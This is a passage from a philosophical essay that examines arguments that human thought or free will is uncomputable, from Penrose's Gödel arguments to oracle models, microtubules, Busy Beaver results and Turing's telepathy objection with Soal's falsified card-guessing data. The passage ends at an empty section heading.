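Penrose admitted that there could logically be an algorithm too obscure for anyone to see that it was sound, but he thought this far-fetched. Our remote ancestors did not need to solve problems in set theory to survive, so he could not see how natural selection would have given them a sound algorithm for it. He thought it must have favoured a general ability to understand, which he believed is not computational. But natural selection might equally have favoured a general ability to learn that is computational, and it need not have produced anything perfectly sound.

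Penrose also replied that if engineers built robot mathematicians, they would know the procedures that had produced the robots' circuits, even if the circuits were too complicated for anyone to follow. From these procedures, he argued, one could construct the formal system behind the robots' mathematics. That may be right, but one can know how to construct a system without knowing that it is consistent. Engineers who know how they trained a language model, for example, may still be unable to promise that it will never contradict itself.

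### Stapp's gap

In 1994 Penrose also gave the argument in terms of Turing machines. Let C_q(n) be the qth program running on the number n. One program might look for the smallest whole number that is not a sum of n squares, counting zero as a square. Given 3, it stops at 7. Given 4, it runs for ever, because every whole number is a sum of four squares. Let A be a procedure that takes q and n and stops only if C_q(n) runs for ever.

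When A is given the same number n twice, its result depends only on n, so one of the listed programs, say the kth, does the same computation, and A(n, n) = C_k(n) for every n. Now let n be k, so that A(k, k) = C_k(k). If C_k(k) stopped, A(k, k) would stop too, which would mean that C_k(k) runs for ever. This contradiction shows that C_k(k) never stops. A reader who follows the argument knows this, but A cannot confirm it because A(k, k) never stops either.

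The physicist Henry Stapp, in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, found a gap in the step of Penrose's argument that introduces A. Suppose that whenever someone works out that a program runs for ever, a computation in her brain produces the answer. It does not follow that a single rule, stated in advance, turns each question into the computation that answers it. Stapp thought such a rule would be more startling than the conclusion Penrose wanted to draw from it, since it would in principle remove the need to search for solutions to problems in number theory.

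Penrose could fill this part of the gap. If a person is a single program, A can be the procedure that simulates her, asks her whether C_q(n) ever stops, and stops if she says it doesn't. But Stapp also argued that the rules of this A would be the rules of her brain, down to its atoms, and she does not know those as a mathematician knows the axioms of arithmetic. She can therefore conclude that C_k(k) never stops for some number k, but she can't say which number. A superhuman mind that understood the whole program could work out k and know that this particular C_k(k) never stops. Her knowledge is much vaguer, and Penrose doesn't show that a computation in her brain could not produce it.

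### The ideal mathematician

Penrose did not think that human error affected his argument. Mathematicians can correct their mistakes, he wrote, and when they do, they measure their work against an ideal standard. He was concerned with what they could see in principle, with enough time and perseverance. He granted that, at first sight, real mathematicians might be entirely computational even though their ideal is not, but he asked how they could then strive towards that ideal.

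No program computes the halting function, but a program can get closer to it the longer it runs. It answers "no" at first and switches to "yes" if the program it is checking halts. A mathematician with unlimited time who eventually corrects every mistake can do many things that no living person can. So even if no computer could reproduce what she does, it doesn't follow that the same is true of any human being.

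The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related objection, that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce it all. Penrose replied that a program with a stored answer for every possible question would need vastly more memory than a person has, and that whoever stored the answers would first have to know which were right. This is a good reply to a proposal to store the answers, but it doesn't show that a program of reasonable size could not work them out.

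### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which is meant to work even if nobody can find out which machine the mathematician is. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered it more interesting than the first, although most critics had ignored it.

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof open to human mathematicians. Penrose abbreviates this to "I am F".
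2. I trust my own methods, so if I am F, then F is sound. So is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
3. If F′ is sound, its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just inferred G(F′) from "I am F", and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can infer from that.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Chalmers blamed step 2, arguing that a reasoner certain of its own soundness ends up in a contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. Penrose replied that this happens only if the reasoner can make claims of every kind. He limited his argument to claims that one Turing machine or another never stops. He imagined a reasoner that makes all the true claims of this kind and no false ones, and that can believe this about itself without contradiction.

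Penrose's imaginary reasoner, however, is not a computer. As Feferman explains, a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic is right in all its claims of this kind if and only if it is consistent. The statement that F is consistent is itself such a claim, since it means that a machine searching F for a contradiction will never stop. Gödel's second theorem shows that if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose can say that people are certain of their own soundness in a way that no consistent machine could be, but a critic can answer that people are only confident of it.

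If a machine really were F and reasoned as Penrose does, it would infer from "I am F" that F′ is consistent. F′ would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So the machine would conclude that it was not F. It would be wrong about this, although everything it said about arithmetic might still be correct. A mathematician who finds Penrose's reasoning convincing therefore can't rule out that she is such a machine.

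Even a sound version of the argument would not show that the extra power came from free will. Penrose thinks it comes from undiscovered physics, which he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have looked for inside neurons. He suggested that a mathematical theory might determine people's choices precisely and still be compatible with their feelings of free will. He also wrote that he was not at all sure what his views on free will were.

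### Adding the sentence is a mechanical step

If a system cannot prove its Gödel sentence, a mathematician who trusts the system can add the sentence as an axiom. A program can do this too, although it may look like an act of insight. Given the rules of F, the program works out the number m, writes the sentence, and adds it to the axioms. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, which the program can also add.

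| System | How the program makes it | What it still cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| F₀ | start with Peano arithmetic | G(F₀) |
| F₁ | add G(F₀) to F₀ | G(F₁) |
| F₂ | add G(F₁) to F₁ | G(F₂) |
| F_ω | combine F₀, F₁, F₂ and all the later systems in this series | G(F_ω) |
| F_ω+1 | add G(F_ω) to F_ω | G(F_ω+1) |

ω (omega) marks the first stage after infinitely many others. A program cannot finish making infinitely many systems, but it can list all their theorems by working on each system in turn, so F_ω is also an ordinary formal system.

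Lucas foresaw this reply. He called the extra procedure a "Gödelizing operator" and said that a mind could take it into account and find a sentence that the improved machine cannot prove. A mind can do this, but it does so by repeating the same mechanical move, which another program outside the machine could make just as well. Lucas has not shown that a person can make this move for the system that matches her.

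The step can also go wrong. Feferman, correcting a slip in Penrose's book, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the *negation* of its Gödel sentence added. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this new system is consistent too, although its extra axiom is false. But adding the new system's own Gödel sentence, which is true, makes it inconsistent. So always adding the next Gödel sentence is safe only for someone who already has reason to trust the system.

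### Where a choice comes in

The series continues past F_ω+1 to a second infinite series, then a third, then an infinite series of infinite series. A stage like F_ω has no system just before it, so to make one, a program needs a description of the stages that lead up to it, which is itself a small program that lists them. Some descriptions are faulty because they lead round in a circle or back for ever without reaching a starting point, and no algorithm can pick out all the proper ones.

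In 1939 Turing proved that, for such series, whenever it is true that a particular machine never stops, there is a proper description that leads to a proof of this at a surprisingly early stage. For example, a machine that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture never stops if the conjecture is true. We can write a description that lists F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, but checks one more even number before each entry. If it ever finds an exception, it jumps to the stage *after* the one it is describing.

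If the conjecture is true, the jump never happens, so the description is a proper description of an infinite series, and the stage after it proves the conjecture. In outline, the proof is that an exception would have made the description circular, so that a system contained a statement of its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent system. But to choose this description knowing that it is proper, someone must already know that the jump never happens, and therefore that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

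In 1962, Feferman extended the method by adding stronger principles at each stage, to the effect that what the system proves about numbers is true. He showed that a suitable series of stages reaches every truth of arithmetic. Here too, someone has to choose the right descriptions, and Feferman and Penrose agree that no algorithm fixed in advance can do this for every stage.

Someone who always freely chose the right description would have a power that no program has. Nothing suggests that mathematicians have this power. They accept a description when they have an argument that it is proper, and a program can use the same argument. When they have no argument, as with the description based on Goldbach's conjecture, they can't tell whether the description is proper, and neither can a program.

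### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, and it is absolutely unsolvable if no human proof could settle it.

If a machine can prove exactly what people could ever prove, and all of it is true, then the machine's Gödel sentence is true but people can never prove it. Logicians can turn that sentence into a claim about whole-number solutions to an equation. So either the mind is not a machine, or some problems of this kind are beyond human reach. Gödel's theorem does not settle which. According to Penrose, Gödel could not rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that matched human mathematical understanding and that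 people might even come across, though they could not see that it was sound.

The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes with approval, thought that even this either-or statement was less clear than it looks, because it is not obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine. The philosopher Peter Koellner tried to make it precise in two 2018 papers. He set out formal rules for an idealised notion of what people can prove, and showed that Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from them but that they neither prove nor refute either half of it. He then examined Penrose's "I am F" argument, which needs rules for truth and provability that also apply to statements about truth and provability. Under the rules he chose, the argument fails. Someone could propose different rules, but would have to defend them without assuming that minds are not machines.

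### Non-algorithmic understanding in physics

In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues applied similar reasoning to the universe in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system from which algorithms would derive space, time and everything else. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that such a system could not derive every truth. They conclude that a complete description of nature needs "non-algorithmic understanding", and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

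If this were right, premise 3 of the simulation argument would be false, but the conclusion does not follow. To simulate a world, a computer has to work out what happens next, or the odds of it, but does not have to settle every general question about that world. For example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A laptop can run it exactly, step by step, although no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether all the squares will eventually switch off. Similarly, a program could simulate a mathematician without being able to prove everything that is true of her.

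### What machines now prove

We can't infer from any of this how good at mathematics programs can become. Lucas accepted in 1961 that machines could in many respects be far better than people at producing truths of arithmetic, and he called the question he thought they couldn't answer niggling, even trivial. No list of achievements by machines can refute him, because he claims only that for any machine there is a truth it cannot produce. Another common but weaker claim is that ordinary mathematical research depends on a kind of insight that algorithms lack. Feferman thought that such research required understanding, and that machines could not share this understanding with us. Recent results count against this weaker claim.

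FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in 2025, the best programs solved only a few of its problems, but later programs have solved many more.

These problems have known answers, which makes them a poor test of research. A better test is a new result, such as the OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős. Some results found by programs also come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves.

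Programs can therefore find and prove new results using only computation. This is true even if they got their insight from human mathematicians. Human students also learn from other mathematicians, and a program that acquires an ability from written proofs has that ability.

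## Free choice as an uncomputable calculation

Ordinary mathematics seems to need only computation, but a libertarian might still say that free choice needs more. On this view, when someone chooses freely, something in her reaches a result that no program could compute. This is a stronger claim than saying her choices are hard to predict. If it is true, and the results show in what she says and does, people have a capacity that no computer can reproduce.

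### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop, for every program and every input. Running a program can show that it stops, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one.

To prove that no program solves the problem, suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when its input is its own text. Contrary loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists. Lloyd's contrarian used the same trick with a time limit.

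The proof rules out only a program that is right about every machine, so a program could still be right about a great many of them. The problem is no easier for machines that start on a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing out its own input.

### What an oracle would do

In 1939 Turing imagined a machine with an extra component that answers questions no ordinary machine can answer in general. He called this component an oracle and said nothing about how it might work, except that it could not be a machine. Given a description of any program, an oracle for the halting problem would output, in one step, whether the program ever stops.

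Such an oracle could settle major open problems in mathematics. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine with 25 states that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Anyone with the oracle could settle the conjecture by checking whether this machine ever stops. The same method would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, using a machine with 744 states.

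Even the oracle could not solve the halting problem for programs that consult it, because a programmer could write a version of Contrary that also consults the oracle. Deciding whether those programs halt would take a stronger oracle. Programs that consult the stronger oracle would in turn require an even stronger one, and so on without end.

Several imaginary devices would act as oracles. In one, a computer circles a rotating black hole and runs forever, while an observer who falls in receives its answer after a finite time. Another is a neural network in which the strength of one connection is an infinitely precise number whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem. Some proposals use information from the future. The logician Martin Davis complained that hypercomputation amounts to putting uncomputable information in and getting uncomputable results out. His complaint applies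 to the neural network, but less to the black hole, where the extra power comes from unlimited time.

### An oracle in the brain

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, suggest that free choice is an uncomputable process. They assume that people have libertarian free will and ask what this would imply for physics. They argue that a free choice has to break the laws of physics, whether those laws fix every outcome or give only the odds. When the laws give only odds, the average result over many trials almost certainly comes close to the one the odds predict, and they call this restriction on freedom a "probability pressure". They conclude that a free agent must have a part outside physics.

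The argument about odds is weak. A fair coin that has landed heads ten times is still as likely to land heads as tails, so the long-run average does not force the next result. Likewise, if the student switches to a proof by contradiction seven times in ten, that long-run rate describes her choices but does not force any of them. Someone who rejects this argument could still accept the rest of the model.

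In the model, two influences act on a person who has to choose. "Constraint" comes from her desires and instincts, and "guidance" from her understanding of what each option would lead to. A program could compute either. Free will is the power to follow guidance when constraint pulls the other way, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how much of it she has. If guidance alone would lead her to an option with probability g, and constraint alone with probability c, she takes it with probability

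αg + (1 − α)c

Suppose the student understands that she should switch methods, so g = 1, but would switch only four times in ten if she followed her stubbornness, so c = 0.4. With α = 0.5, she switches with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Nayakar and Srikanth give the examples of a saint, with α near 1, who reliably does good despite his human nature, and a "conscientious criminal", with α = 0.5, who knows what is right and does it half the time. They count the saint's behaviour as free even though it is predictable, which seems sensible.

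A short program could do everything described so far. The contrary claim rests on a proof much like Lloyd's. If an algorithm could predict every agent's choices, someone could use it to build an agent that does the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts it will do, so no such algorithm exists.

This is correct, but here too the contrary agent is a program, and two lines of code are enough to defy a prediction, so the proof gives no reason to think that human choices are uncomputable.

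### An endless ladder of causes

Calling the result libertarian is also problematic. Nayakar and Srikanth describe free will as a kind of "uncomputable determinism", in which a choice that looks random in physical terms follows a definite rule that no Turing machine could apply. But if a rule and the agent's state settle the choice, then earlier events settle it, and the rule's uncomputability does not affect the agent's freedom.

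In *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2014) consider the possibility that the mind causes departures from physical law. Either a higher law governs these departures, or they are also free, in which case something higher still must cause departures from that higher law. If this series stopped anywhere, the last step would be either determined or random, so they propose that it never stops. Each level corresponds to a stronger oracle than the one below, so a machine could not compute a free choice even with an oracle from any of these levels.

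An endless ladder may only postpone the question. If all the levels together settle what the student does, she could not have chosen otherwise while they stayed the same. If they do not, it is unclear what makes the remaining difference hers rather than a matter of chance. Nayakar and Srikanth reply that free will is a new kind of cause, besides determination and chance, but the ladder describes only where this cause would act, not what it is.

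They also suggest that it would reach the body through oracles in the brain that let higher influences through. These oracles would work below consciousness, since they think conscious activity is arguably no more powerful than a Turing machine. The only reliable way to find out what someone would freely choose would be to offer her the choice and see. They conclude that no program could simulate the free choice of a human being, or presumably of an animal.

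They think that savants' rare and extreme talents, such as naming the weekday of any date, may draw on an oracle, and that pattern recognition may too. But a short formula gives the weekday of any date, and programs recognise patterns in pictures and speech. The 2012 paper also mentions the idea that free will evolved because it lets an organism give up a small advantage to reach a larger one, like a walker who climbs out of one valley to get to a deeper one. Programs have been able to do this since the 1980s using simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution at random to avoid getting stuck.

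The theory predicts that neuroscientists who trace an action back through the neurons will reach a final "flicker" with no visible cause, which looks random but makes sense in a wider context. Nayakar and Srikanth accept that nobody could distinguish the flicker from ordinary chance, and that their theory is "not scientifically falsifiable". But if the oracle's influence can never be told apart from chance, a program with a random element will behave in the same way, and the oracle adds nothing to what people can do.

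### Programs that read themselves

Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, reaches a similar view while writing mainly about the ethics of creating future people. His argument depends on the claim that a free action is "the execution of an uncomputable function". A cat that sees a rat runs its chasing program, but a person who sees a doughnut can notice her urge to eat it, consider the urge from a distance, and decide not to act on it. Baek compares this to the difference between a running program and one stored on a disk as data for another program to read. In his view, people are uncomputable because they can treat their own programs as data.

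Programs can do this too, as Baek says in the same passage. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a machine, can translate its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a programmer can write any program so that it has access to a complete copy of itself. A program could check a planned action against its goals and cancel it, much as a dieter decides not to eat the doughnut.

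Baek also misapplies the word "uncomputable". No algorithm can predict what every program will do, but each particular program still computes a computable function, as Lloyd's deciders do. Self-inspection can make behaviour hard to foresee and may well matter to freedom, but it does not let a program or a person compute anything that a Turing machine cannot.

### Why a coin does not help

Adding chance, in the form of a fair coin, does not let a machine compute functions that are otherwise uncomputable. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved that if a machine with a fair coin can produce the right values of a function, each with a probability of more than one half, then a machine without a coin can compute that function.

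The proof uses a kind of majority vote. Suppose the coin machine has to give the value of the function at 5. A program without a coin simulates the machine on every possible sequence of tosses, first the two sequences of one toss, then the four of two tosses, then the eight of three, and so on. Suppose that with three tosses the simulated machine has output 12 on five of the eight sequences, 9 on two, and nothing yet on the last. Five eighths is more than half, so the program outputs 12. If the coin machine gives the right answer with a probability of over one half, that answer must reach a majority after some finite number of tosses, and a wrong answer never can, because less than half of the probability is left for it.

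The program may take far longer than the coin machine, since twenty tosses already give over a million sequences, but the theorem is only about what machines can compute, however long they take. It also covers biased coins, as long as a program can compute the bias to any number of digits, because the program can then weight each sequence's vote by its probability.

In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the theorem, Phillips objects that an endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certainly an uncomputable sequence. That is true, and a machine that printed its tosses forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program without a coin could. But its chance of printing any particular sequence chosen beforehand is zero, so copying out tosses is no use for producing the uncomputable sequence that answers a given question.

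The exception is a coin whose bias is itself an uncomputable number. A machine can estimate that number by tossing the coin, and so can list things that no ordinary machine can. Suppose the bias, written in binary, has a 1 in its nth place if the nth Turing machine stops and a 0 if it does not. One example machine in the 1956 paper estimates such digits from the proportion of heads in 100 tosses for the first digit, 10,000 for the second and a million for the third. At one toss a second, the sixth digit would take over 30,000 years.

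Nayakar and Srikanth say that α is generally uncomputable, which makes a free agent in their model rather like a coin of this sort. But nothing in the model suggests that the digits of α encode anything useful. Nearly all numbers are uncomputable, so if physical quantities vary continuously, an ordinary bent coin probably has an uncomputable bias too. A program that used α correct to ten decimal places would also simulate the agent very well. To detect the difference, an experimenter would have to watch the same person make over 10¹⁹ similar choices, and a long life lasts fewer than 4 × 10⁹ seconds.

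### Gravity and microtubules

Penrose has a more specific idea about where uncomputable processes might occur. In quantum theory a particle can be in a combination of different places, called a superposition, and a measurement finds it in only one of them. Penrose proposed that gravity makes superpositions collapse even without a measurement, after a time of about

τ = ħ/E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum theory and E is an energy that grows with the masses in the superposition and the distance between their alternative positions. A single electron could stay in a superposition almost for ever, but a cat's superposition would collapse too quickly to notice. Standard quantum theory treats measurement results as random, but Penrose suspects that something uncomputable decides the outcome of a collapse.

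Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, thin protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry materials inside them. In the theory he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons share a superposition, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. If there are about forty such moments a second, the superposition has to last 25 milliseconds.

The usual objection is decoherence. Water molecules and ions constantly collide with everything in a cell, and each collision helps to destroy a superposition. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, 250 billion times shorter than the theory requires. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had assumed a superposition of positions 24 nanometres apart, whereas the theory needs a separation no larger than an atomic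 nucleus. Their own estimate of 10 to 100 microseconds was still at least 250 times too short, but they argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might protect the superposition for long enough.

Two experiments published in 2024 encouraged supporters of the theory. One found that proteins give off absorbed ultraviolet light more efficiently when assembled into microtubules than when separate, as a predicted quantum effect implies. In the other, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who led the rat experiment, has since argued that such findings support a quantum theory of consciousness. But the rats might have responded the same way if anaesthetics disturb the ordinary work of microtubules, and an effect of light on proteins does not show that neurons can share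 a superposition.

Neither experiment tested whether anything in a microtubule is uncomputable. Ordinary quantum effects would make the brain harder to simulate, but not uncomputable. Penrose's argument requires a departure from standard quantum theory that makes brain activity uncomputable. Even if gravity causes quantum states to collapse, the outcomes might still follow the probabilities that standard theory predicts.

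### How anyone could tell

Suppose someone claims to have an oracle in her brain, and experimenters ask her whether each of a thousand programs ever stops. Maudlin's objection to Penrose applies here too. Some program would give the same thousand answers, so no finite test can prove that she is computing an uncomputable function.

A short program could correctly determine which of the thousand programs eventually stop. If it had the number that stop, it could run all thousand side by side until that many had stopped, then conclude that the rest never would. There are only 1,001 possible numbers, from 0 to 1,000, so one of 1,001 nearly identical programs, each with a different number built in, gets every answer right. However, that program might take an unimaginably long time to run, and nobody could say beforehand which one it was.

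Scientists accept many general claims on finite evidence, however, and they could do so here. The experimenters would choose programs whose behaviour nobody knew, record her answers, and wait for other people to settle the cases. Running a program can sometimes confirm that it stops, but showing that it never stops requires a proof. If other people could do no better than toss a coin on these questions, the probability of her getting fifty in a row right by luck would be about one in a million billion.

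This would still leave the possibility that her brain runs an unusually good program. Given enough time, a program could also find any answer that the experimenters can verify with a proof, by going through all possible proofs in order. The experimenters would therefore have to measure how her success changes with difficulty. A program that relies on particular methods will do well where those methods work and badly elsewhere. If she kept answering just as quickly and reliably while the programs in the test became larger and stranger, an oracle would begin to look like the better explanation.

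### The Busy Beaver

Suitable questions come from the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine with the symbols 0 and 1 can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Anyone who knew S(n) could settle the halting problem for all such n-state machines, because a machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n, though people can hope to find individual values.

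The first four values of the busy beaver function are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter C |
| B | write 1, move right, enter C | write 1, move right, enter B |
| C | write 1, move right, enter D | write 0, move left, enter E |
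| D | write 1, move left, enter A | write 1, move left, enter D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, enter A |

A computer can run this machine in less than a second. The hard part was proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

In 2022 Tristan Stérin started a website, bbchallenge.org, where volunteers could work on the problem. Most of them had no academic position, and some never gave their names. Five-state machines have about 16.7 trillion rule tables. The volunteers reduced these to 181,385,789 machines by filling in a rule only when a machine first needs it, and by treating tables that differ only in state names as the same. They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in a large family halt. A typical decider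 looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. If it finds such a set, the machine runs for ever.

No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so the volunteers had to write a separate proof for each. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks each step of an argument. The proof confirmed that S(5) is 47,176,870.

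An oracle would have made this work unnecessary. A programmer could write one program that runs every five-state machine side by side and stops if any of them halts after more than 47,176,870 steps. In 1989 a person with an oracle could have said at once that this program never stops. Without an oracle, people took 35 years to reach that answer, with a great deal of programming and checking. The volunteers were ingenious, but their record is what one would expect of people who have to search for methods and find out which ones work. A libertarian may still say that they used free will to invent the deciders.

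### Six states

Nobody knows S(6). bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026) credits mxdys with finding the current champion in June 2025. It stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, where the arrows stand for repeated powers. This number can be described with two towers of powers, each written as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. The first tower has 65,536 twos, and its value is the number of twos in the second. The value of the second tower is 2↑↑↑5. No computer could run the champion step by step to the end, so mathematicians had to work out from its rules that it stops.

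*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the behaviour of 1,094 six-state machines was still unsettled. Volunteers call some of these "Cryptids", because each one stops only if a hard-looking problem in arithmetic has a certain answer. The best known is Antihydra, which generates a sequence starting with 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd number n by (3n − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. Antihydra stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. Of these first ten numbers, three are odd and seven are even.

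Antihydra would be a poor test of the supposed oracle. Nobody can prove that it runs for ever, but anybody would guess that it does, because the chance that it ever stops is below 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million if odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to. Blanchard and colleagues mention a more useful machine, which by a similar estimate has a two in five chance of stopping. Nobody has ever settled many cases like that one correctly before anyone had a proof.

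She could also settle S(6) with a single answer, by saying whether any six-state machine still running when the champion stops will ever stop. If not, the champion's running time is S(6). And she could answer questions that cannot be settled within Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. One 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the theory. By Gödel's second theorem, if the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs for ever. Aaronson conjectures that the theory may be unable to determine the Busy Beaver value for machines with as few as 20 states.

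Computer programs are making the same kind of progress on these problems as people. Dos Santos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a system around the language model Gemini that examines a machine's steps, proposes arithmetical rules that summarise many steps at once, and proves the rules in Lean. It found and proved exact descriptions of eleven of the unsettled six-state machines, none of which had a published analysis. These descriptions turn the question of whether each machine stops into one about arithmetic, as earlier work had done for Antihydra, but they do not answer it. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports that, in a related game that uses a different kind of program, Jason Yuen used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that all 140 remaining candidates run for ever, though the result was still tentative.

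Even if someone did correctly answer every question about whether a machine stops, linking this ability to free will would need a further argument. Each question has only one right answer, because a machine either stops or it does not, so a person who always answers correctly has to give that answer. She could give a different one only by being wrong.

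## Clairvoyance in a card-guessing game

Clairvoyance would not involve any uncomputable function. A card has one of four suits, and a program given the suit could easily print it. The difficulty is getting the suit to the program without observing the card.

Turing took this up in his 1950 paper, as the last of nine objections to thinking machines. He discussed clairvoyance and precognition, along with telepathy (passing thoughts directly between minds) and psychokinesis (moving or changing things by thought alone). He said he would like to discredit them all, but that the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, was "overwhelming". He thought anyone who accepted it would soon have to give up the idea that human bodies move only according to the known laws of physics and similar laws. That idea is close to premise 2 of the simulation argument, and Turing thought the objection was quite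 strong.

### 130 cards out of 400

In Turing's example, the interrogator in the imitation game holds a playing card and asks each player for its suit. The human player, a good telepathic receiver, gets 130 cards right out of 400. The machine can only guess at random and gets perhaps 104, so the interrogator can tell the human from the machine.

If each card comes from a full, shuffled pack, a random guess is right with probability 1/4, so luck alone should give about 100 correct answers out of 400. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores stray from this average, is √(np(1 − p)) for n independent guesses that each have probability p of being right. Here it is √(400 × 1/4 × 3/4) = √75, or about 8.66. Roughly two thirds of people who were only guessing would score within 8.66 of 100.

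The machine's 104 is an ordinary score, less than half a standard deviation above 100. The man's 130 is 3.46 standard deviations above 100 (30 / 8.66). The probability of scoring 130 or more by luck is about 0.00045, or one in 2,200. That is impressive if he is the only person tested, but among 2,000 people who were only guessing, at least one would probably do as well, so the interrogator should test him again.

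Even if the man's ability were real, he would learn very little about each card. Naming one of four equally likely suits takes two bits of information. Someone who is right 32.5 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the other suits, gets about 0.02 bits per card, about a hundredth of what he would get by looking at the card.

### The telepathy-proof room

Turing noted that a machine would naturally choose its guesses with a random number generator, which the interrogator might unknowingly influence by psychokinesis. The machine could then score better than chance too, and the interrogator might be unable to identify it. Or he might identify it by clairvoyance, without asking any questions. To prevent this, Turing proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". He compared telepathy to a player listening with his ear to the wall while the interrogator talks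 to himself.

The room would keep the game fair, but it would not answer the objection that humans have an ability computers lack. If the man can tell what the cards are, shutting him in the room only stops him from using that ability. Turing also didn't explain how to build the room, which would be difficult without knowing how telepathy worked. His worry about the generator is more useful, because it suggests that a machine might share these powers. If thoughts can influence a random device, they can influence a program that uses one.

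### Soal's score sheets

Turing did not say which experiments had convinced him. He seems to have been impressed by the American parapsychologist J. B. Rhine, who began to report successful card guessing in 1934. The most celebrated British results came from Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, whose career Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes in detail. Soal tried Rhine's method without success and publicly attacked Rhine's work as careless. According to The Skeptic's *From the archive*, a colleague then urged him to compare his participants' guesses with the cards just before and just after the intended one. Scored this way, two participants had done much better than chance.

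Soal tested one of them, Basil Shackleton, from 1941 to 1943. He prepared lists of random digits from 1 to 5. For each guess, an experimenter held up the next digit at a hole in a screen, and an "agent" on the other side looked at the card in that position in a row of five animal pictures. Shackleton, in the next room, wrote down an animal. Most of his guesses were wrong, but they consistently matched the agent's next card more often than chance. In tests of clairvoyance, the agent only touched the backs of the cards without knowing which was which, and Shackleton always scored at chance.

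The other successful guesser, Gloria Stewart, made over 33,000 guesses and got 25 per cent right, where luck would give 20. She made about 1,650 more correct guesses than expected. The standard deviation for that many guesses is about 73, so her score was over 22 standard deviations above chance. Luck cannot explain such a result, but the calculation assumes that the records are honest.

Soal's card-guessing results with Shackleton were not reliable. In 1960 it became known that an agent at one session had said she saw Soal changing 1s into 4s or 5s. Soal claimed to have lost the original Shackleton sheets on a train, but he had sent copies to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. Working from these, Betty Markwick reported in 1978 that the supposedly random lists contained repeated sequences of up to 25 digits. Some of the repeats had an extra digit, which almost always made one of Shackleton's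 guesses correct. Soal had probably left gaps, or digits that were easy to alter, and filled them in once he knew the guesses. Two or three such changes in every 50 guesses would be enough to raise a score from 20 to 25 per cent.

Markwick and Donald West later found that most of Stewart's records were also copies, some with forged signatures. By then nobody could tell whether any of Soal's successful results were genuine. Turing could not have known this in 1950, but the evidence he called "overwhelming" counted only against luck, not against cheating.

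### Pictures behind a curtain

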